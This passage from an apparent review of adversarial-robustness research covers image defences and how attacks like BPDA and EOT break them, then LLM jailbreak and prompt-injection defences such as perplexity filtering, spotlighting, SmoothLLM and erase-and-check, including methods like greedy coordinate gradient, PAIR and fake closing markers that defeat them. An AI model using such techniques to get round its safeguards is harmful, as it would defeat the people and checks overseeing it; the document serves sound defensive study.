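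Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly withstood L2 changes of 2.9 on 75% of pictures, which implies a classifier that is 75% accurate under changes of 1.45. The best classifier at the time managed 30%. The likeliest explanation is weak testing, since most of the 14 had faced only static attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them. One detector did face an adaptive attack, on handwritten digits, but the attack was allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so it could often just swap one digit for another.

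The comparisons date from 2021, but some of the claims still look implausible. The claim for one 2018 detector implies 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) set a record of 73.7% on the standard test, which uses a smaller budget of 8/255.

Tramèr has not proved that unlimited computing wouldn't make robust classification easier. If it did, a good detector would not imply a breakthrough. Results from certified defences still fit the theory well. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that perturbation budget. Detection may therefore offer a real gain by doubling the perturbation budget a defence can handle.

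The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of *ε*/2 never add up to more than *ε*. The size of a sticker on a road sign, counted in pixels, doesn't qualify. Jailbreaks have no natural perturbation budget, so the reduction gives no direct reason to doubt a jailbreak detector.

### Accuracy that depends on fragile features

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which no training method can make a model robust without lowering that accuracy.

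Each input in the example is a dog or a cat, described by one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, but its sign is wrong 5% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, each might average +0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, with random variation of about 1, so a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

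Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but enough to move the average of a dog's weak features from +0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on the weak features then drops from 99.9% to about 0.1%.

A better classifier can't avoid the problem. A dog with a correct strong feature and shifted weak features looks exactly like an ordinary cat with a wrong strong feature. Any classifier must treat the two alike, so it is right about the attacked dogs only as often as it is wrong about the cats. Animals with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs misclassifies 1% of them, so it can be wrong about at most a fifth of these animals. It is then right about at most a fifth of the attacked animals with a correct strong feature. Since these are 95% of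 all animals, its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

The limit rises quickly as ordinary accuracy falls, reaching 76% for a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Robustness is therefore possible in this example, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Robust learning can need more data

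In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, even unlimited data would not remove the trade-off. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case where a robust and accurate classifier exists but takes many training examples to learn. Their inputs have *d* values and scatter around two opposite centres, one for each class. The scatter is mild enough that a single training example gives 99% ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed to withstand L-infinity changes of size *ε* grows roughly as *ε*²√*d*. At the same *ε*, going from colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 would multiply that number by about seven.

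This holds for any learning method. With few examples, a learner can estimate the centres only roughly, and each of the *d* values gives only a weak clue to the right answer. On ordinary inputs, these clues add up to a reliable answer. But if each clue is smaller than *ε*, an attacker can cancel them all, and the learner can do no better than chance.

The need for extra training examples can disappear with other kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose values are all either −1 or +1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes a small attack completely, so one example is enough again. Scans of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a defence that succeeds on them may fail on photographs.

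On CIFAR-10, a network that Schmidt and colleagues trained to resist attacks did so on almost all of its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, which is consistent with a shortage of data. Unlabelled pictures may make such a shortage easier to fix, since *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that they gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones did.

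### People as a counterexample

People recognize animals accurately, and changes too small to see don't fool them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) takes this as evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, and that the trade-off between the two comes from limited data and the way models learn from it.

Even correct extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose the right answer always equals the first of two inputs, so the true weights are 1 and 0. A learner that has seen no relevant data sets both weights to 0. It is then given a correct example in which both inputs and the answer are 1. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit, 0.5 and 0.5, which moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the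 first, the learner's predictions get worse overall.

Raghunathan and colleagues address the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by keeping the robust model's answers close to those of an ordinary model on a large set of unlabelled inputs. They proved that this removes the trade-off for linear models when the training labels contain no errors. On CIFAR-10, it improved both kinds of accuracy compared with plain adversarial training.

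Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply to Tsipras and colleagues more directly. In four image collections, they found that pictures from different classes were at least three times the usual attack size apart, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures. When the gap between classes is more than twice the attack size, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust. The dogs and cats in Tsipras and colleagues' example have no such gap, because their features overlap.

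However, building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, and a real learner has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but argues that a robust one may be impossible to learn from the available data.

People are also less robust to altered pictures than they seem. In the 2024 study of robustness limits, people misclassified many of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled the study's best model. A small change can make a 32-by-32 thumbnail unrecognizable, even though pictures from different classes can be far apart in pixel values. Tsipras and colleagues add that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore.

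Experiments give conflicting results on whether more data reduces the accuracy cost of adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this cost shrank on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could help ordinary accuracy when data was scarce and hurt it when data was plentiful. The trade-off is probably not inherent to image recognition, but it persists in practice. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of similar design, still reports ordinary and robust accuracy separately because a combined score would hide the trade-off.

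### When attacks only need to be costly

Worst-case theorems show that a successful attack exists, but a defender may be satisfied if finding it takes more effort than it is worth. Most encryption is secure only in this sense, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any text. A guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. For many policies, such as a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run, there is no such algorithm. Anyone can add a harmful action to the end of an arbitrary program, and that action runs only if the original program finishes. A perfect guard would therefore have to predict whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved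 in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

The theorem sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in ordinary use. A guard could hold a finite list covering 99.9% of the outputs that ordinary users receive, pass the permitted ones on the list and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would wrongly block less than 0.1% of the time. (No general recipe exists for compiling such lists.)

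A guard with low average error can still fail often against an attacker, who chooses the inputs. According to Amer and colleagues, the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their success rate, times the minimum harm from a success. If one use in 1,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed and each success does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $100 per use, however well the guard handles all other uses. The theorems don't give these numbers, so a defender has to estimate them from experiments and experience.

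The theorems also have different implications for how much work an attacker must do. Time-lock puzzles take little computation to make, so a weak prompt filter adds almost no work for someone attacking a model that will decode and answer hidden requests. Improving the model's own refusals would probably help more. Tramèr's reduction applies to detectors that withstand every attack within the perturbation budget. A detector that fails this test might still force an attacker to spend hours on each picture, which could be enough to protect a low-value target.

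Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions on an AI system if the monitor sees every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor only has to recognize a forbidden action when the system attempts it, which avoids the hard problem of predicting what the system will do. This works for a rule such as "never delete a file", but not where the harm lies in the content of a message, because the monitor then has to judge the text before it goes out.

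## Experiments on changing the input

Only experiments can show how much harder a defence makes an attack. Input modification is easy to test because the defender puts a program in front of an existing model without changing the model. Most methods for images did well in their first tests but failed against attackers who took the defence into account. Methods for text have had much the same results.

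### Rounding off colours

Adversarial changes are small, so the simplest defence is to discard small differences. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) did this by reducing colour depth. An ordinary picture stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. With 4 bits per value, only 16 levels remain, 17 apart on the old scale, and the program rounds each value to the nearest one. If an attacker raises a pixel's value from 102 to 110, rounding returns it to 102.

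Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, none of them designed to account for the rounding. The unprotected model got 2% of the altered pictures right, and rounding raised this to 45%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 94.8% to 93.1%.

The results behind this average differ widely between attacks. Rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 84% against an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, but only from 15% to 21% against the one-step gradient attack. The first gain is probably larger because the smallest successful change moves a picture only just across the boundary, so almost any disturbance can move it back.

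Larger changes survive because rounding can also magnify them. A value of 105 rounds to 102, but if the attacker raises it by 8 to 113, it rounds to 119, so the change grows from 8 to 17. If pixel values are spread evenly, this happens to 8 in every 17 of them and the change disappears in the other 9, so the average change is still 8. The attack on the linear dog-and-cat classifier works by adding up thousands of small changes, so rounding would make almost no difference to it.

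Xu and colleagues used rounding as part of a detector and did not recommend it on its own. The detector compares the model's outputs before and after several such transformations and rejects the picture if they differ too much. It caught 85% of the successful static attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary pictures. They warned that an attacker who knew about the rounding could place pixel values just to either side of a threshold, and that the detector needed more testing against adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) showed that an adaptive attacker could beat colour rounding with small changes.

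### Compressing, rebuilding and resizing

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Much of an adversarial change is fine detail, so compression might remove it. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found that compression often reversed most of the damage from small one-step attacks but was not enough against larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the loss of fine patterns. An attacker who knows this can put the changes into coarser patterns instead.

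Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared JPEG and colour rounding with three more elaborate methods on ImageNet:

- Cropping: classify 30 random crops of the picture and average the answers, because an attack may depend on exactly where its changes fall.
- Total variation minimization: keep a random half of the pixels and fill in the rest with the smoothest picture that fits them.
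- Quilting: rebuild the picture from a library of a million small patches taken from clean photographs, so that no pixel the attacker touched remains.

The attacker in the main test had the model's weights but didn't know that a defence existed. With cropping, the model classified 40–60% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 76% of untouched ones. With the other two methods, it classified 30–40% of attacked pictures correctly. Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimization and quilting to resist attackers who knew about them too, because both are random and neither has a usable gradient.

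In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) relied on randomness alone. Their program enlarges each picture by a random amount and places it at a random position inside a slightly larger frame, so an attacker can't know which of 12,528 possible arrangements the system will use. With this defence, accuracy stayed at 97–98% under two attacks that had reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 0%, but it fell to 52% under a strong one-step attack. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition. Xie and colleagues considered it computationally impossible to attack all the arrangements at once.

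### Hidden gradients

Most of these methods had made the gradient useless to the attacker without making the model much more robust, an effect researchers call gradient masking. With colour rounding, for example, raising a pixel value from 102 to 103 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. A larger change in the right direction would still fool the model.

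*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, supplied two tools for seeing past it, and both became standard. The first, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), replaces the troublesome transformation with a smooth one, but only when computing the gradient. For JPEG compression or colour rounding, the simplest replacement is to pretend that the transformation does nothing:

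1. Transform the picture as the defence would, and give the result to the model.
2. Compute the gradient for the transformed picture.
3. Use that gradient to change the *untransformed* picture, and repeat.

The gradient is slightly wrong, but the transformed picture looks so much like the original that the errors matter little over many steps. Step 1 has to use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

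The second tool, expectation over transformation (EOT), is for attacking randomized defences. At each step, the attacker samples several random versions of the defence, computes a gradient for each and uses the average to change the input. The attacker doesn't have to try all 12,528 arrangements of a resized picture, because a change that works on many random samples will usually work on the rest. For another randomized defence in the study, ten samples per step were enough.

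Athalye and colleagues applied these tools to nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Six of those fell completely and the seventh fell partly, within the perturbation budgets their inventors had chosen. (The inventors of one of the six had proposed it as a way to characterize attacks, not as a defence.)

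Guo and colleagues' strongest defence dropped to 0% accuracy. Random resizing also fell to 0%, from 32.8% in its inventors' worst result, even though the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Another defence combined a new encoding of pixel values with adversarial training. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding made the defence weaker because the model had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

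The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

The paper also lists warning signs that a test is too weak. For example, an attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed, since they could replace the whole picture. If such an attack fails, the attack itself is flawed. Another warning sign is a one-step attack that does better than a many-step one.

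### Regenerating the picture

Diffusion models revived the idea of cleaning pictures. The denoisers used with randomized smoothing run once on each of many noisy copies, and the vote among the classifier's answers gives a certificate. *DiffPure*, the best-known cleaner without a certificate, makes a single noisy copy and regenerates the picture from it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, reasoned that the noise would mask the attacker's changes but leave the main shapes intact, and that the diffusion model would then restore the detail using patterns learned from ordinary pictures.

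The populations of clean and attacked pictures provably become harder to tell apart as the program adds more noise. However, the proof doesn't establish how similar they are at the modest noise level the defence uses. More noise would bring them closer but would also erase what the picture shows.

In the first results, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best classifier of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. DiffPure also did better against kinds of attack that the adversarial training had not included. When one such attack bent the pictures slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, DiffPure got 55% of them right, while a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks got only 4.8%.

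Diffusion-based purification was difficult to test properly because computing the exact gradient in the usual way means keeping every denoising step in memory, and there are too many to fit on a graphics processor. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that numerical errors made this attack weak, and instead computed gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning process. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed the exact gradient by saving the picture after each step and recalculating the rest when needed, which takes about twice as long.

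The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under each method. Each test used a sample of about 510 pictures.

| How the attacker estimated the gradient | Source | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend the cleaning does nothing (BPDA) | Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 81.4% |
| Adjoint method | Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6% |
| Shortened cleaning process | Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8% |
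| Exact gradient | Du and colleagues, 2026 | 42.8% |

The defence is essentially the same in every row, so most of the 39-point drop comes from better attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA does badly because a diffusion model changes even clean pictures substantially. BPDA treats the defence as if it did nothing to the picture, which is reasonable for JPEG but not for a diffusion model.

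Other cleaners lost even more accuracy. Lee and Kim reduced one diffusion cleaner's accuracy from 75.6% to 24.1%, and Du and colleagues reduced that of a cleaner built on an older kind of generative model from 54.9% to 6.1%. They also found that DiffPure had 22% accuracy on 100 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, compared with the 40.9% reported in the original paper. Cleaners at first seemed more accurate than adversarial training, but these results put them far below it.

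DiffPure's results for L2 attacks have held up much better. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues measured 77.7% robust accuracy when averaging over 50 cleanings, compared with the 78.6% first reported. That budget is less than a third of the L2 size of a full 8/255 attack, so this is an easier test. The result is also plausible because randomized smoothing can certify most CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of that size.

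### Whether the attacker can try again

DiffPure adds fresh noise each time, so the same altered picture may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. A test that submits the picture only once therefore understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, both criticized single-attempt tests for this reason. *DiffBreak* also concluded that diffusion cleaning fails once a test allows repeated attempts.

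A defender can clean each picture many times and average the answers. This makes the outcome more predictable and can change how effective an attack appears. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues rechecked the attack with 50 cleanings per picture, accuracy was 61.6%. They argue that counting an attack as successful the first time it works overstates its strength. That is correct for a system that averages 50 cleanings, but such a system needs 50 times the computing. If a system cleans each picture once and lets users try again, an attack should count as successful the first time it works.

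Randomness seems to account for much of DiffPure's original score. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the regeneration steps, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the random numbers and concluded that the cleaners mostly evade attacks and do little to remove the attacker's changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities* mapped how cleaners respond to changes in the picture and reached a similar conclusion. Cleaning usually weakened or redirected a change but rarely restored the original.

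The lowest estimates come from tests that are harsher in other ways. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated the worst-case accuracy of a diffusion cleaner at 14.1%, or 9 pictures out of 64. *TARO* (2026) reports that a low-frequency attack from the DiffBreak project reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion cleaners to 0%. That attack makes broad, smooth changes that look natural, and it has no fixed pixel budget, so the 0% isn't comparable with the figures in the table. It does show that a cleaner designed to remove fine, noise-like changes may have no effect on other kinds. *TARO* also proposes a new cleaner that held up better, but DiffPure's history is a good reason to wait for other researchers to attack it.

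These attacks take a lot of computing time. The one in Keep It Real ran on two data-centre graphics processors for two days, and an earlier attempt used about 2,000 hours of processor time. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down doesn't make a model more robust, and better methods can make an attack faster.

### Filtering and rewriting prompts

A similar problem arose for language models in 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated jailbreak called greedy coordinate gradient. It uses gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. The string usually looks like gibberish, and three simple defences exploit this.

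A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds too surprising. A small model reads the prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability for each token, based on those before it. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If four ordinary tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.001 and their perplexity is about 5.6. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives a perplexity of about 3,160. A filter with a limit of 1,000 would pass the ordinary tokens and block the gibberish.

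A long prompt can hide a short gibberish string, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. If the four gibberish tokens follow 36 ordinary ones, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 11. Filters can avoid this by checking a few tokens at a time.

Neel Jain and colleagues tested both versions in their 2023 paper *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The filters caught nearly all of the strings that greedy coordinate gradient produced. But they do not stop jailbreaks written in fluent English, and they block some harmless prompts that look strange.

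In paraphrasing, another language model rewrites the prompt before the main model receives it. This is meant to preserve the request but disrupt the attack string, which depends on its exact characters. In the same study, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna, a small open model, from 79% to 5%, about the same as for forbidden requests without the string. A jailbreak that relies on meaning, such as a persuasive story, may still work after paraphrasing.

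Retokenization keeps the wording but changes how the program divides it into tokens. It might split "breaking" into "break" and "ing". The model can still read the sentence, but the attack may fail because the attacker chose the string for its effect as a particular sequence of tokens. Jain and colleagues found that retokenization helped on some models, though less than paraphrasing did.

### Separating data from instructions

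Prompt injections need a different approach because the hidden instructions are often fluent. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The developer can put markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or convert it into a simple code that the model can read. The developer then uses the system's instructions to tell the model never to obey anything in the marked text.

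Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in 2024, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They hid instructions to output a particular word in documents that GPT models had to process. The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time without a defence and less than 2% of the time with the better forms of spotlighting. The weakest form was putting markers around the untrusted text. An attacker who learns what the markers look like can write a fake closing marker, so that the instructions after it appear to come from outside that text.

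Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The model then reads the user's request last, which may make it less likely to follow an instruction in that text. In *AgentDojo*, a 2024 test of AI agents that handle tasks such as email and banking, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found that sandwiching cut the success rate of a fixed injection against GPT-4o from 58% to 28%.

All these experiments used static attacks on models that are now out of date. The adaptive search by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat both spotlighting and sandwiching almost every time, and it is a better guide to how these defences perform against a determined attacker.

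### What the simple methods still offer

The strongest argument for the simple methods is that they need few resources. Rounding colours and resizing pictures take almost no computing, and neither requires retraining the model. Xie and colleagues' random resizing lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Spotlighting and sandwiching can be as simple as a few extra lines in a prompt. Paraphrasing takes more computing because it needs another run of a language model, and diffusion cleaning is so slow that Nie and colleagues ruled it out for real-time use.

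Input modifications also stop some attackers. Many people who attack a deployed system probably copy a published method without adapting it, and the static results are a fair guide to how well such attacks will work. Even against unadapted attacks, the benefit depends on the attack, as the results for colour rounding show.

Xu and colleagues add that a detector can be useful even if a persistent attacker would eventually beat it. An attacker who has to experiment on the live system will set off alarms, and the operator can block the account before an attempt succeeds. This doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the model and the defence. Someone also has to watch the alarms, which adds work to a defence that otherwise needs few resources.

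## Smoothing applied to text, and a test of its assumptions

Several text defences check many altered copies of a prompt, much as randomized smoothing does with images. Two of them, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, come with theorems, but these require assumptions about the attack that the Gaussian certificate for images does not.

### Why Gaussian noise doesn't suit words

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but text is made of discrete characters or tokens with no values in between. Text defences therefore hide or replace some of them at random, and the size of an attack is the number it changes.

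This kind of noise gives a much weaker guarantee. Any noisy copy of an altered picture could also have come from the original, so the votes on the original carry some information about the votes on the altered picture. But suppose the noise hides each word of a prompt with probability 0.1, and an attacker replaces one word. The new word stays visible in 90% of copies, and none of those could have come from the original prompt. Even a unanimous vote on the original guarantees only 10% of the votes after a one-word change, and 1% after two. Replacing words at random instead of hiding them helps little, because the noise almost never picks the attacker's word as the replacement.

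Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derived the best possible bounds for both kinds of noise and applied them to detectors of harmful prompts. To get a useful certificate, they set the detectors to raise an alarm when as few as about 5 in 100,000 noisy copies looked harmful. With a million copies per prompt, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of two tokens. At an alarm threshold of 10% of copies, the radius in their test cases fell to zero.

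A larger radius would not always be better. Changing two or three words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a detector certified against every such change would have to block the harmless version too. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on average, their prompts stayed harmful under any change of up to about two tokens. A real jailbreak, however, may add 20 tokens or reword the whole request, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text has changed.

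### SmoothLLM and the fragile string

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from a weakness in the attacks. The gibberish strings that greedy coordinate gradient produces usually stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence exploits this:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each, such as 10%, at random.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
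3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the answers from the winning side.

Each prompt therefore needs as many runs of the model as there are copies.

The theorem assumes that the attack always fails once at least *k* characters of the attack string have changed. The chance that a single copy is safe is then the chance that the noise changes at least *k* of them. In the attacks on Llama 2, an average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the attack string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. A copy is then safe with probability 0.99 if five changes break the attack, and 0.78 if it takes eight.

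Suppose there are five copies, each safe with probability *p* independently of the others. The majority is safe if three, four or five copies are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.8 this comes to 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or 0.94. For *p* = 0.3 it is only 0.16. Voting therefore improves a defence when a single copy is usually safe and weakens it when a single copy usually isn't, and adding more copies strengthens both effects.

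In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two small models and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters were changed. On Llama 2, the curve they fitted for scattered changes levelled off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero, and with ten consecutive characters changed, about 10% of attacks still worked. They propose a weaker assumption, under which a small share of copies may remain dangerous after *k* changes. An operator estimates that share from known attacks.

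This is more realistic, but an average across attacks can mislead. Suppose 5% of altered copies still produce a jailbreak. If every attack string works on 5% of its copies, a vote among five copies cuts the success rate to about 0.1%. If 5% of the strings work on all their copies, the success rate stays at 5%, and an attacker only needs to find one of those strings. The image certificate covers every change below a certain size, whereas these certificates cover only strings that are fragile enough. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

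### Erase-and-check and the recoverable request

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) deletes parts of the prompt instead of scrambling it. In the simplest version, a filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

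If an attacker adds up to *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches attacked prompts at least as often as the filter catches the bare requests. It doesn't use a vote, and its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. The guarantee requires that deleting at most *d* tokens brings back the original request and that the filter recognizes that request as harmful. Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters doesn't contradict this, because their attacker disguises the request itself.

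Kumar and colleagues certified a 92% detection rate on a standard set of harmful requests, using Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier trained for the task reached 100% on 120 test requests. When the same classifier checked only the full prompt, as an ordinary filter does, optimized strings of 20 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

The guarantee takes more computation when the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. Covering 20 tokens at the end takes 21 checks, but the number of possible deletions grows exponentially when the tokens may be scattered. With a limit of six scattered tokens, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt. Each extra check also adds a chance of refusing a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts.

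### Rewriting the copies

A fluent jailbreak, such as a request wrapped in a story, has no fragile string to break and may have no separate part to delete. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the prompt. The rewrite may summarize the prompt, paraphrase it, translate it into French, correct its spelling or apply one of three other changes. A summary, for example, might drop the story and leave a plain request that the defended model refuses. A small trained network chooses the changes to suit the prompt.

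Ji and colleagues ran two automated attacks that produce readable jailbreaks directly against defended models. In PAIR, an attacking language model keeps revising its prompt in response to the target's answers. AutoDAN evolves new jailbreaks from ones that people wrote. On Vicuna, semantic smoothing cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. SmoothLLM, which replaces random characters, cut them to 48% and 56%. Even with semantic smoothing, more than a third of the attacks succeeded, so it won't stop a persistent attacker. The tests used 50 harmful requests and models that are now out of date.

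Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words in each copy of the input, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote. Its published certificates apply to classifying short texts when an attacker replaces words, so they do not cover jailbreaks.

### An audit with prompts in public circulation

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested these four methods, along with a perplexity filter and a monitor that watches whole conversations. It ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation, without the moderation that companies add to their own services. The 100 prompts came mainly from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and relied on role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the pattern each defence should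 produce if its assumption failed.

The study has 13,800 records, but 9,000 of them belong to the perplexity filter and the conversation monitor. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for prompts sent in a single message.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
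| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No method gave consistent protection. Self-denoised smoothing had the lowest average attack success rate, but this was less than three percentage points below the undefended average, and the reduction came entirely from Granite. In 11 of the 30 model-defence pairs, attacks succeeded more often than without a defence. The choice of model mattered far more, since four undefended models had lower attack success rates than Phi-4 or Granite had with any of the five defences.

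Several details match the predictions. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as expected if the harmful intent is spread through the whole text. The perplexity detector flagged none of the prompts, because they were fluent. Self-denoising tends to rebuild a role-play prompt, since the 70% of words left visible largely determine the rest.

### How far to trust the audit

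The attackers did not adapt to the defences. This makes the failures more convincing, because a defence that can't stop prompts copied from Reddit is unlikely to stop someone who studies it. It also makes the few improvements weak evidence of security.

The count of 11 pairs that got worse is less informative than it looks. Four models refused every undefended single-turn prompt, so 20 of the 30 pairs started at zero and could not improve. Six of the other ten pairs improved.

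Five of the 11 increases also occurred under erase-and-check and the perplexity filter, which can only block prompts and so cannot make a model comply. Yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap that large on 100 prompts, so the runs probably differed in their set-up or in how the judge labelled the responses. The same problem could affect the other comparisons.

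In their audit of erase-and-check, Pratap and colleagues report 91 missed jailbreaks among records where *every* shortened version was unsafe. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged those versions, the published procedure would have blocked all 91, so the audit may have tested something different.

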